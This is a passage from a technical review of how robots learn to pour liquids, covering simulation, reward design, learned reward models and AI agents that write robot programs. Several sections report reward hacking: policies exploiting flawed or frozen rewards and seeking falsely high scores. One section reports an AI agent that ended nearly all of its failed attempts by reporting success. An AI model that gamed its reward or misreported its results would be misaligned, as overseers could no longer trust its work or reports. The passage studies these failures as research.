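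Ranges that are too wide waste practice on unrealistic cups. They also force a compromise if the robot cannot sense the property that varies. Suppose the robot trains on the fraction reward, which is highest when the cup is 60% full, but has no information about the cup's size. It then has to pour the same amount into every cup. If the simulated capacities are evenly spread, the best amounts are as follows.

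| Simulated cups | Best single amount | Result in the smallest cup | Result in a 500 mL cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 500 mL | 208 mL | 83% full | 42% full |
| 60 to 500 mL | 87 mL | 27 mL over the side | 17% full |

Adding small cups makes the robot badly underfill the large ones, and it still pours far too much into the smallest. Some methods train for the worst cases instead of the average. Minimising the largest error over the wider range gives a pour of 64 mL, which still overflows the smallest cup slightly and leaves the 500 mL cup 13% full. He and Xu consider such caution useful when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise think it reduces performance needlessly.

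A robot that can sense the cup's capacity does not need to compromise. A robot may also be able to infer the size during the pour if its policy has a memory. For example, the liquid rises one and a half times as fast in cup B as in cup A, so a policy with a memory could estimate the cup's width from the flow and the rising level. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* notes that many policies trained with randomisation use recurrent networks, which have this kind of memory.

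### More cups, same goal

Randomisation changes p(ξ), the set of scenes in which the policy trains, but not R, the reward it learns to maximise. He and Xu similarly distinguish the *simulation-to-reality gap*, a difference in images or dynamics, from the *task gap*, a difference in the reward or goal. A wrong reward belongs to the task gap, and training in more varied scenes does not correct it.

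The volume reward is highest for a 300 mL pour, so the robot learns to overflow small cups reliably. If the simulated capacities are evenly spread from 150 to 500 mL, a policy that always pours 300 mL overflows 43% of the cups. Early in training, the robot's pours might vary around 300 mL with a standard deviation of 50 mL, which would overflow a 250 mL cup 84% of the time. Once practice has reduced the standard deviation to 10 mL, the robot overflows that cup practically every time.

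Randomising cup colour is safer because colour does not change the right pour. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the general argument. If the right answer depends on one property of an image, such as an object's position, but not on another, such as its texture, training on random values of the second property encourages the network to ignore it. Practising with cups of random colours therefore encourages a robot to ignore colour when it pours, as long as its pours are scored correctly.

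Randomising cup size can backfire for the same reason. If the reward is for filling the cup to 60%, the right amount depends on the cup's size, so the robot learns to take size into account. But the right amount under the volume reward is always 300 mL, so practising with random sizes teaches the robot to ignore size when deciding how much to pour.

Continuing to learn the reward during randomised practice does not solve this either. If every demonstration used a 500 mL cup, pours into other cups appear only in the practice data. Maximum-entropy updates therefore tend to lower the reward for those pours, even clean ones.

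Size randomisation therefore helps only if each simulated pour gets the right score for its cup. One solution is to have the simulator calculate the fill fraction and the spilled volume, which it can do for any cup because it stores the cup's capacity and the position of all the liquid. A person still has to choose the target fill fraction, or decide whether the task calls for a fixed volume instead. This solution replaces the learned reward with a hand-written one, although the demonstrations can still give the robot a starting policy.

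The other solution still uses a learned reward but adds information about the new cups. An expert pours into a selection of simulated cups, or ranks the robot's attempts, and the robot relearns the reward from the larger dataset.

### Sound and simulated pours

A policy can also learn from simulated pours without any reward. *The Sound of Simulation* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used a planner with access to the geometry and fill level of the simulated containers. The target for each pour was a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the source's contents. The planner calculated the required tilt, and a policy learned to copy the resulting motion.

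The researchers randomly scaled dimensions such as cup openings and bottle heights. They also varied the liquid's density, viscosity, colour and transparency, as well as the camera position, lighting and textures. The source container always started about 70% full. To add sound, they further trained a video-to-audio model on 1,031 clips of real pouring, then used it to generate a soundtrack for each simulated pour. The policy learned from images, sound and the arm's joint positions, with no data from a real robot.

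Wang and colleagues tested the policy on a real arm with eight pairs of containers, including a thermos with a paper cup, a drinks can with a plastic cup, and a sake carafe with a sake cup. The robot made twelve pours with each pair, pouring all four amounts from each of three starting positions. The error was the difference between the amount poured and the target, divided by the target. Averaged over the eight pairs, it was 0.52 for a policy that used only images and 0.40 for the policy that also used sound. Even with sound, a robot told to pour 100 mL would typically miss by about 40 mL.

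Sound reduced the error for every pair, by 29% for opaque containers and 16% for transparent ones. It could be especially useful for preventing overflows, because its pitch changes with how much room is left in the container.

In these tests, however, the target depended only on the source container. If the containers started 70% full, as in the simulation, emptying the source would have overflowed the receiving container in four of the eight pairs. The sake cup holds 35 mL, so even a quarter of the carafe's contents, 38 mL, would have been too much. The error measure doesn't include spillage, so a pour that overflowed the sake cup could still count as accurate. The results show that a policy trained on simulated containers can pour from real ones with limited accuracy, but not that it adjusts the amount to the receiving cup.

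Wang and colleagues also report that the policy did not generalise well to extreme shapes. Much larger or irregular containers can cause sloshing that the simulation did not include. The *FUNCanon* policy also trained entirely in simulation, and it poured well with unfamiliar objects.

### Twenty-five versions of one reward

If a simulator supplies the measurements, someone still has to combine them into a single score. Van Buuren (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of PPO Cost Functions on Skill Mutation*, a master's thesis from TU Delft, tested how much the combination matters. A simulated arm learned by reinforcement learning to pour from a glass into a container on a scale. The hand-written reward was

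R = w_s · S · exp(−t/w_t) − w_e · E,

where S is the added force on the scale, t is the elapsed time and E is the effort of the arm's joints. The weight w_s stayed the same throughout. Van Buuren tried five values for each of the other two weights, from 1 to 49 for w_t and from 0 to 0.6 for w_e.

The value of w_t determines how much the robot gains by hurrying. The reward for the same scale reading is about 148 times as high after three seconds as after eight when w_t is 1, but only 11% higher when w_t is 49.

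Van Buuren trained three policies for each of the 25 combinations and ran each policy ten times, for a total of 750 simulated pours. Sixteen combinations produced policies that completed the task, and five produced nothing usable. The other four produced different behaviours, such as tracing the container's rim, shaking the glass or sweeping it sideways as if watering plants. The sweeping policy emptied the glass but never got enough liquid into the container.

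The same weights sometimes produced different behaviours across training runs, so the weights do not explain all the variation. Van Buuren also classified the behaviours by eye. Even so, one combination near the baseline failed consistently, which suggests that modest changes in the weights can greatly affect behaviour. Demonstrations with a single cup may be consistent with a wide range of such weights.

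Every run used the same container, so the study does not test cup size. But the reward would probably cause problems with a smaller container, because it does not penalise spilling. Van Buuren suggests adding a spillage penalty in future work.

### What simulated liquids get wrong

A spillage penalty is only as accurate as the simulated liquid. The liquid in van Buuren's simulator consisted of particles with adjustable properties such as viscosity, surface tension and *cohesion*, the tendency to stick together. Schenck and Fox (2018), in *SPNets*, explain a common method for moving such particles. At each time step, gravity and other forces act on the particles. The method then estimates the density ρ around each particle from its neighbours and calculates a pressure,

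pressure = λ · max(ρ − ρ₀, 0),

where ρ₀ is the liquid's normal density and λ is a constant. Where the particles are too crowded, the pressure pushes them apart. Further corrections account for cohesion and surface tension, keep particles out of solid objects and apply viscosity.

The particles are much larger than the finest details of a real flow. Schenck and Fox's program needed about a fifteenth of a second to calculate one time step for 9,000 particles. If 9,000 particles represent 300 mL, each stands for a cube of liquid about 3 mm wide. A film thinner than this can run down the outside of a real spout and cause a spill, but it cannot form in such a simulation.

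Researchers can correct some of the error, because it comes from wrong settings. Schenck and Fox simulated a ladle scooping and pouring liquid, and looked for the values of cohesion and viscosity that best matched nine recorded sequences. They recovered the correct values every time, even from a flat projection of the liquid. But the recordings came from another simulator, so the experiment shows that researchers can find the settings when the liquid behaves much like the model, which real liquids may not do.

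Errors in the model itself are harder to fix. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot for which randomising the dynamics was not enough. The researchers first had to improve the simulated motors, and then randomised only what was still uncertain. Similarly, if a simulator cannot represent liquid clinging to a spout, randomising the viscosity will not prepare the robot for it.

Simulated sensors can be wrong too. Van Buuren discarded the early data because the simulated scale often gave false readings during the first few seconds. Learning can be difficult even when the simulation runs well. Khan and colleagues mention FluidLab, a 2023 set of simulated liquid tasks that includes latte art. Common reinforcement learning methods struggled on these tasks.

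The robot can correct many of these errors by sensing the real pour as it happens. If the liquid flows faster than it did in simulation, the weight on a scale rises faster, and the robot can turn the source container upright sooner. A microphone or a camera that tracks the liquid level can serve the same purpose.

Feedback can't correct every error, because the robot cannot take back liquid that has left the source. Huang and colleagues tested a simple controller that tilts a cup at constant speed until the scale shows the target, then turns it back. Its average error was 33.5 mL at 20 degrees per second and 4.5 mL at 5 degrees per second. The most accurate earlier system they cite used both vision and weight and had errors below 5 mL, but took 20 to 45 seconds per pour.

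Feedback also can't correct a wrong target, and it may make the result worse. Suppose the robot keeps pouring until the scale under a 250 mL cup shows 300 mL. Unless the spilled liquid collects on the scale, the reading never reaches 300 mL, and the robot pours until the source is empty, spilling the excess onto the table.

### Practice with a scale

Huang and colleagues also used a scale to let a robot improve through practice. They began with 284 human pours from nine source containers into one receiving container. They trained a small recurrent network to set the rotation speed 60 times a second. Its inputs were the current tilt, the weight poured so far, the starting and target weights, and the source container's height and curvature.

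The method labels each pour with its actual outcome instead of the intended one. If someone tried to pour 150 mL but poured 165 mL, the recording becomes a correct example of pouring 165 mL. The demonstrators therefore didn't have to be accurate. The robot's own failed attempts provide useful training data in the same way.

With a red cup from the training set, the robot missed the target by 3.7 mL on average, compared with 12.4 mL for people pouring from the same cup. It did nearly as well with several new containers but badly with a wine bottle and a blue bottle, both much taller than the containers used in training. It poured too much in every test with the wine bottle. The researchers then let the robot practise separately with each of these two bottles and with a measuring cup, and trained the model further on the relabelled attempts.

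| Source container | Practice pours | Average error before | Average error after | Error with red cup after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle | 36 | 51.2 mL | 15.8 mL | 31.9 mL |
| Blue bottle | 54 | 55.8 mL | 14.4 mL | 25.3 mL |
| Measuring cup | 36 | 11.3 mL | 8.4 mL | 4.8 mL |

Practice reduced the errors with both bottles by about 70%, but the robot lost some of its skill at pouring from the red cup. Huang and colleagues suggest storing a separate model for each bottle and choosing the right one before pouring. They also tried including the human demonstrations in the further training, which gave errors of only 7 to 9 mL with the red cup and 17.4, 12.7 and 8.0 mL with the practised containers. A single model could therefore handle both old and new containers reasonably well.

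The skill also carried over from one bottle to the other. The model that had learned from the human pours and the wine bottle missed by 26.4 mL with the blue bottle, about half the original error, before it had practised with that bottle. This suggests that practising with a few well-chosen containers could improve pouring from a wider range, although each condition had only 15 test pours.

This work covers how a policy handles changes to the source container. It uses no reward function. A person sets the target amount, and the scale measures how much the robot poured. The researchers assumed the receiving container was large enough to prevent spilling, so the robot never had to decide how much a small cup could hold.

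The relabelling could also hide spills if the receiving cup were small. When the robot pours 300 mL into cup B, about 249 mL stays in the cup. A scale under the cup would record a 249 mL pour, and that pour would enter the training data as a perfect example of pouring 249 mL. The system could detect the spill by weighing the liquid in a tray around the cup, and then leave that pour out.

### Practice with a human judge

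*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) relied on a human supervisor to judge each attempt. The robot had to grasp a cup of mixed nuts and snacks with a robotic hand and empty it onto a plate. When it succeeded, the supervisor pressed a key, which gave a reward of 1. The robot also received small penalties for taking too long and for jerky movements.

The robot first learned to imitate 64 demonstrations, which took an hour to collect. It then made 741 attempts over 6.8 hours and learned from the recordings in several rounds of offline reinforcement learning, updating its policy between rounds. Finally, it made another 129 attempts over 1.5 hours while learning from each new batch.

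Success in 50 test pours rose from 48% after imitation to 92% after the second stage and 100% after the third. By the formula for clean pours in a row, 50 successes in 50 attempts are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The success criterion was also lenient. Only spills from poor alignment counted as failures, so a pour could succeed even if some of the food bounced off the plate.

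When Lei and colleagues then replaced the nuts with water, the policy succeeded 90% of the time without further training. With a source container of a different shape and size, it reached only 60% after one to three hours of extra practice. This container was probably the long-spout teapot, the only one in the paper's list of pouring variants with a clearly different shape. After similar practice, the robot reached 100% with a different towel in a folding task and with a reversed arrangement of pins in a bowling task.

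An incorrect learned reward is unlikely to explain the 60%, because a person judged whether each pour had succeeded. The robot may have needed more practice, or it may have misjudged the position of the spout. Pouring from a teapot is a different movement, since the liquid leaves from a narrow tip well away from the pot's body. As in Huang and colleagues' tests, the researchers changed the source container. The plate had no rim for the liquid to reach. The result shows that a correct reward does not guarantee quick adaptation to a new container, but it doesn't measure how well the robot would fill a smaller cup.

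Both forms of practice on the real robot take time for every new container. At the pace of López Guevara and colleagues' experiments, 36 practice pours take a little over an hour, and a scale and a tray can score them automatically. In *RL-100*, someone had to judge 870 practice attempts, which took more than eight hours for one cup and one plate. A model that recognised successful pours from camera images would remove most of the judging, if it worked correctly on unfamiliar cups.

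## Reward models trained on many tasks and objects

Much of the work on robot rewards since 2025 has aimed to replace the human judge with a *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Researchers train one model on recordings of many robots, tasks and objects, then use it to score attempts at tasks outside the training data. *Large Reward Models* (2026), one such project, cites at least eight others from 2025 and 2026. The approach could help with unfamiliar cups because the recordings contain far more containers than one household would use for demonstrations.

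### Comparing two videos

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) introduced an early reward model of this kind, called DVD, in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*. DVD is a network that estimates whether two videos show the same task. At each training step, the researchers took one video, a second of the same task and a third of a different task. They adjusted the network to score the first and second videos near one as a pair, and the first and third near zero. Some videos showed a robot, and the rest came from a public collection of more than 220,000 clips of people doing simple things with everyday objects.

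To use DVD, a person films one example of the task. The robot considers many action sequences, and a second network predicts what the camera would see after each. The robot then carries out the sequence whose predicted video best matches the person's.

In one simulated test, the robot had to close a drawer, turn a tap and push a cup, none of which were tasks DVD had been trained on. The robot succeeded 33% of the time when DVD was trained only on robot videos, and 55% when the training also included nine kinds of human action. With twelve kinds, success fell to 46%. On a real arm in an unfamiliar scene, the best version closed a toy kitchen door in 13 of 20 attempts and moved a tissue box in 14 of 20. Versions trained only on robot videos closed the door at most 5 times and moved the box at most 8 times.

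Chen and colleagues tested only coarse movements, and none of the tasks involved pouring. DVD's scores also depend on how finely its tasks are labelled. If every pour in the training videos has the same label, a pour that overflows can match the person's video as well as a clean one does. A policy that practises on the frozen reward may exploit it, as happened in Liu and Zhang's comparison.

### Scoring a whole attempt

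*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) replaces the example video with a written instruction. Its model takes the instruction and a video of the whole attempt, and outputs a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met).

Large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, which teach a model little about failure. Lee and colleagues therefore made failures out of successes:

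1. They gave each successful recording a score of 5.
2. They kept the video but changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial credit for "place the pepper on the shelf" and none for "clean the pot".
3. They kept the instruction but cut the video short, so that it ended before the robot had finished.
4. Another vision-language model checked each new example, and they discarded those whose score did not fit.

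The training data also included more than 7,000 real attempts, good and bad, that people had scored, which brought the total to about 45,000 examples. Without the made-up failures, the average error of the smaller of two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67 points on 2,831 test examples, the lowest of 22 models. Its error varied widely between sources of data, from 0.10 to 1.39 points. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model, came second with an average error of 0.69. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

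This benchmark provides little evidence about new cups. Lee and colleagues used different task descriptions for training and testing but did not separate the objects, so the same cup could appear in both sets. The two data sources whose descriptions mention pouring supplied about 3,000 training examples, some of which show scooping, but no test examples.

### Scoring every frame

A single score at the end of a pour doesn't show which part went wrong. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model that estimates progress at every frame, along with the probability that the robot has finished. The model is also trained to predict which of two videos shows the better attempt.

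In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t is labeled with progress t/T, so the frame halfway through counts as 50% progress. This rule doesn't work for failed attempts, which may make no progress or reverse earlier progress. Liang and colleagues used failed attempts only in comparisons, where the model has to rank them below successes. They also made artificial failures by playing part of a successful video backwards and by pairing videos with the wrong instruction. The full dataset contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

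They tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions, with scenes and some robots that were not in the training data. The table shows what each part of the training added. The first measure is the correlation between the score and the time elapsed in successful videos. The second, Kendall's tau, measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. It ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. The third is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

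| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions tracked progress in successful videos about equally well, but the first was poor at telling a success from a failure. A model can therefore produce a smoothly rising score for every clean pour and still give a high score to a spill. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means the full model ranked 82% of pairs correctly. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the same test.

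Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, gave their model more to compare. Its inputs are the task description and images from several cameras of four moments: the start, the goal, and a "before" and "after" state. The output is a *hop*, which measures how much progress the robot made between the last two. People marked the key moments in successful recordings, and the labels spread progress evenly over the steps between them. If progress goes from p to q, the hop is

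(q − p)/(1 − p) for a step forwards, and (q − p)/p for a step backwards.

Going from 20% to 60% is a hop of 0.5, because the robot has covered half of the remaining distance. Falling back from 60% to 45% is a hop of −0.25. With this definition, a chain of predicted hops always keeps total progress between 0% and 100%.

The goal image could be especially useful for pouring, because a picture of the small cup filled to 60% shows the target level for that cup. A person also provides one demonstration of each new task to adapt the model. In one example, a policy's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% after about 150 practice attempts, which took roughly an hour. Tan and colleagues report that their policies also still worked despite changes in layout, background and objects.

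### Full cups and wet tables

A score can only prevent spills if it falls when the cup becomes too full, and labels based on elapsed time don't ensure this. Suppose the instruction is "pour water into the cup", and half of the training videos end with the cup 60% full and half with it 90% full. If progress is measured from the start of a steady pour, a cup that is 60% full is labelled 1 in the first group and 0.67 in the second. If these two labels are equally common, the best estimate from a single image is about 0.83. A cup that is 90% full is always labelled 1, so it scores higher. A robot that maximises this score will pour to 90% even for someone who wanted 60%.

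None of these videos shows a cup more than 90% full, so they do not determine the score beyond that point. Most of the made-up failures don't help either. Cutting a pour short leaves too little liquid in the cup, and playing it backwards makes the liquid rise from the cup into the jug, so neither shows an overfilled cup. Changing the instruction is more promising, because a video that ends at 90% becomes an example of overfilling if the instruction is "fill the cup halfway". Lee and colleagues' method could generate such instructions, but they do not report a test on fill levels.

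Imprecise scores are probably a smaller problem. *DenseReward* (2026), another model trained with artificial failures, reports an average error of 0.081. If progress runs from 0 to 1 and a steady pour takes up the second half of the task, this error is about 16% of the liquid. Cup B should receive 150 mL, so the error would be about 24 mL, and the cup has room for 99 mL more than it should receive. The model's control test included a cup, but only measured how close the robot's gripper came to it.

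Spills are a separate problem, because a robot can fill the cup correctly and still leave a puddle beside it. RoboReward's scoring rules apply only to the final state. An attempt gets a 4 if it misses one minor requirement, and a requirement counts as minor if the robot has otherwise put the right object in the right place. A correctly filled cup beside a puddle would probably get a 4, or a 5 if the instruction doesn't mention the table.

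A one-point penalty for a messy pour may not be enough to make the robot pour carefully. In their tests on a real robot, Lee and colleagues multiplied the value of a reward by 0.97 for each step of delay. If the score is the reward and each attempt ends with the pour, a clean pour that scores 5 but takes eight extra steps is worth about 3.9 (5 × 0.97⁸), less than a quicker, messy pour that scores 4.

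Liang and colleagues ran the closest test of spills, using their model to detect failures in 100 recordings of seven tasks, including pouring pebbles. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot had not made enough progress. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of failures a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the pebble task, their model scored 0.83, RoboReward 0.73 and GPT-5 mini 0.25.

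However, 70 of the 100 recordings were failures. A detector that flagged every recording as a failure would score about 0.82 on such a mix, so 0.83 is weak evidence unless the pebble recordings contained a larger share of successes. Pebbles are also easier to see on a table than water. The comparison does not distinguish spills from unfinished pours, or large cups from small ones.

When Liang and colleagues trained their model further on a dataset of about 11,000 robot successes, failures and corrections, its ranking score on that dataset rose from 0.44 to about 0.80. A form of fine-tuning that needs only one graphics processor worked almost as well as retraining the whole model. Training on recordings of overfilled cups and missed pours, with cups of several sizes, might similarly improve how a reward model ranks pouring attempts.

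### Practice on a model's scores

Lee and colleagues had a real robot arm practise two tasks in scenes its reward model had not seen. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model trained to reason about robots.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
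| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The Google model's mistakes help explain its poor results. It gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked for a description of the failed drawer attempt, its output described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. The model had apparently described what usually happens when a gripper reaches for a handle. A model that makes the same mistake with pouring might report that a cup has been filled whenever a jug tilts over it.

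RoboReward has a similar weakness. Liang and colleagues found that it often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On that task, practice with their own model raised a policy's success from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward, success reached 55%. On a two-stage task, their model raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. In another example, their model's score fell sharply when a robot dropped a marker on its way to a pen holder, but RoboReward's stayed high. A pouring reward would also need to fall sharply when the stream misses the cup.

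These results may understate how easily a policy can exploit such a reward. Both groups used a practice method called DSRL, which changes only the random noise from which an existing policy generates actions. The robot therefore mostly chooses among movements that its original policy could already produce. A policy trained from scratch has more freedom to find a movement like the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' study.

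The same caution applies to a more encouraging result. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. Tien and colleagues found no reliable link, but their policies did not start from demonstrations. They also compared only rewards that were more than 90% accurate, whereas Lee and colleagues included an untrained reward model and several partly trained ones.

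Tan and colleagues expect policies to find states with falsely high scores, and offer a check. Their model estimates progress once by comparing the current images with the start and once by comparing them with the goal. If the estimates are F and B, with average m, the new estimate gets the weight

w = exp(−α(|F − B|/m)²),

where α sets how strict the check is. With α = 1, estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 keep 99% of the weight, but estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 keep only 37%. When the weight is near zero, the progress score stays where it was.

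An overfilled cup might trigger this check because it looks very different from the empty cup at the start but also differs from the goal image. The robot would then neither gain nor lose reward by pouring more. If neither comparison detects a puddle of clear water, the two will agree and the puddle won't trigger the check.

Tan and colleagues also add the progress scores in a way that, like potential shaping, doesn't change which policy is best. This keeps the robot from pursuing progress for its own sake, but success then has to be defined some other way, which for a pour could be with a scale and a tray.

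### Mapping new objects onto old ones

GIFT keeps a small task-specific reward and changes its input. Amin and colleagues learn the reward from demonstrations with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, then freeze it. A language model, GPT-4o, receives numerical and verbal descriptions of the demonstrations and of ordinary trajectories in the same scenes, and infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. In a new scene, GPT-4o matches each object to a training object that serves the same purpose, or marks it as irrelevant. The frozen reward then scores the new trajectory as if it involved the training objects.

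For example, if the person packed a paintbrush and the inferred goal is "pack art supplies", the method treats modelling clay like the paintbrush and ignores a toothbrush. A method that compares names or pictures may do the opposite, because a toothbrush has a similar name and looks similar.

The simulated tasks were carrying a mug past objects that water would damage, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. The researchers used more than 50 objects across these tasks and tested the rewards on objects left out of training. They measured how often the reward ranked two trajectories in the same order as the simulated person did, using 250 pairs per scene. GIFT's agreement rate was about 20% higher than the next best method's for the backpack and drawer tasks and about 7% higher for the other two. One of the other methods used the same language model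 without the inferred goal, so the goal accounts for part of the gain.

Tests based on a real arm used the reward to choose among four prepared trajectories, each involving a different object. This is an easier test than training a policy on the reward, because the robot cannot search for behaviour that the reward overrates.

GIFT would probably handle an espresso cup's appearance well, because a language model can easily match the small cup to the demonstrated mug if the inferred goal is "serve drinks". But the method changes only the identity of objects and leaves continuous quantities, such as the robot's position, unchanged. If the frozen reward is highest at 300 mL for the mug, it is still highest at 300 mL for the 60 mL cup, and 240 mL spills. If the reward is based on fill fraction instead, the target is 36 mL when the robot measures the new cup's capacity, but still 300 mL when the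 mug's 500 mL capacity carries over with its identity.

Amin and colleagues prove a limit on how much error the matching can add to the frozen reward's scores, but the limit doesn't cover errors already in that reward. If the frozen reward has the wrong target for small cups, its scores can be equally wrong with and without the matching. The method also gives no confidence estimate, and the tests assumed correct written descriptions of the objects.

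### Agents without a learned reward

Some recent systems need neither demonstrations nor a learned reward. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) connected general-purpose AI models directly to robots without training the models on the task. The model reads the instruction, requests camera images, writes a short program that moves the arm, and checks the result before writing the next one.

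Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a real robot arm in 108 trials, nine for each of twelve tasks, and succeeded in 104. Two leading robot policies trained on demonstrations, FLUX 3 Action and pi-0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30. Part of Claude's advantage was that it could restart the arm after a collision, while a collision ended the trial for the other two. Without restarts, Claude succeeded in 94.

None of the twelve tasks involved liquid. The closest was pouring blue cubes onto a plate. The agent succeeded in seven of nine trials, and in the other two some cubes landed outside the plate. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 40% to 97%. In another task, the agent had to nest cups inside the largest one. It succeeded every time, while FLUX 3 Action succeeded three times and pi-0.5 once. The agent can therefore compare cup sizes, but the researchers did not vary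 the sizes systematically.

In 66% of 1,200 simulated attempts at pick-and-place tasks, the agent wrote code to measure a container's rim height, inner width and floor height before putting something in it. These measurements give the capacity of a straight-sided cup, so an agent could use them to calculate how much to pour. It could then use the source cup's dimensions and fill level to find the tilt at which the flow starts. Bagherieh and colleagues did not test this.

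Slowness is a more serious problem with liquids than with cubes. A successful pour of cubes took almost four minutes on average, but the arm moved for only 39 seconds of that time. More importantly, the agent can't change a movement once it has started. It could pour a little, turn the jug upright, look and pour again, but it could not react to a stream that missed the cup. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) avoids the long pauses by having an agent write and refine a program in advance, with robot demonstrations when the agent requests them. The finished programs use live sensor data but no AI agent, and they succeeded in 221 of 240 real trials across eight tasks. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent in control and reached at least 80% success in seven of eight set-ups, some with fast movements. Reusing saved programs made later attempts quicker.

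Without a reward function, the agent has to work out from the instruction what counts as success. On one set of simulated tasks, Bagherieh and colleagues found that nearly all failed attempts ended with the agent reporting success. The instructions left out details such as how far a drawer had to open, and the agent often interpreted them in a reasonable way that didn't match the benchmark's criteria.

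Feedback can supply details missing from an instruction. In a Mahjong task, the agent had to stand a tile at the end of a row but was not told that the tile had to be the right way up. It then practiced, learning only whether each attempt had succeeded, and found the rule by comparing a success with a failure. This rule and a correction to how it used the gripper raised its success rate on new layouts from 10% to 100%.

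Demonstrations can supply such details too. *Encore* (2026) gave an AI agent a few demonstrations to use when writing robot programs. On one benchmark, agents without demonstrations eventually did about as well as those with them. On another, where the instructions left out the goal or how to handle the object, no program written without demonstrations succeeded. "Pour me a coffee" doesn't specify how full the cup should be, so an agent that can measure any cup may still need a demonstration or an answer from the person to know when to stop.
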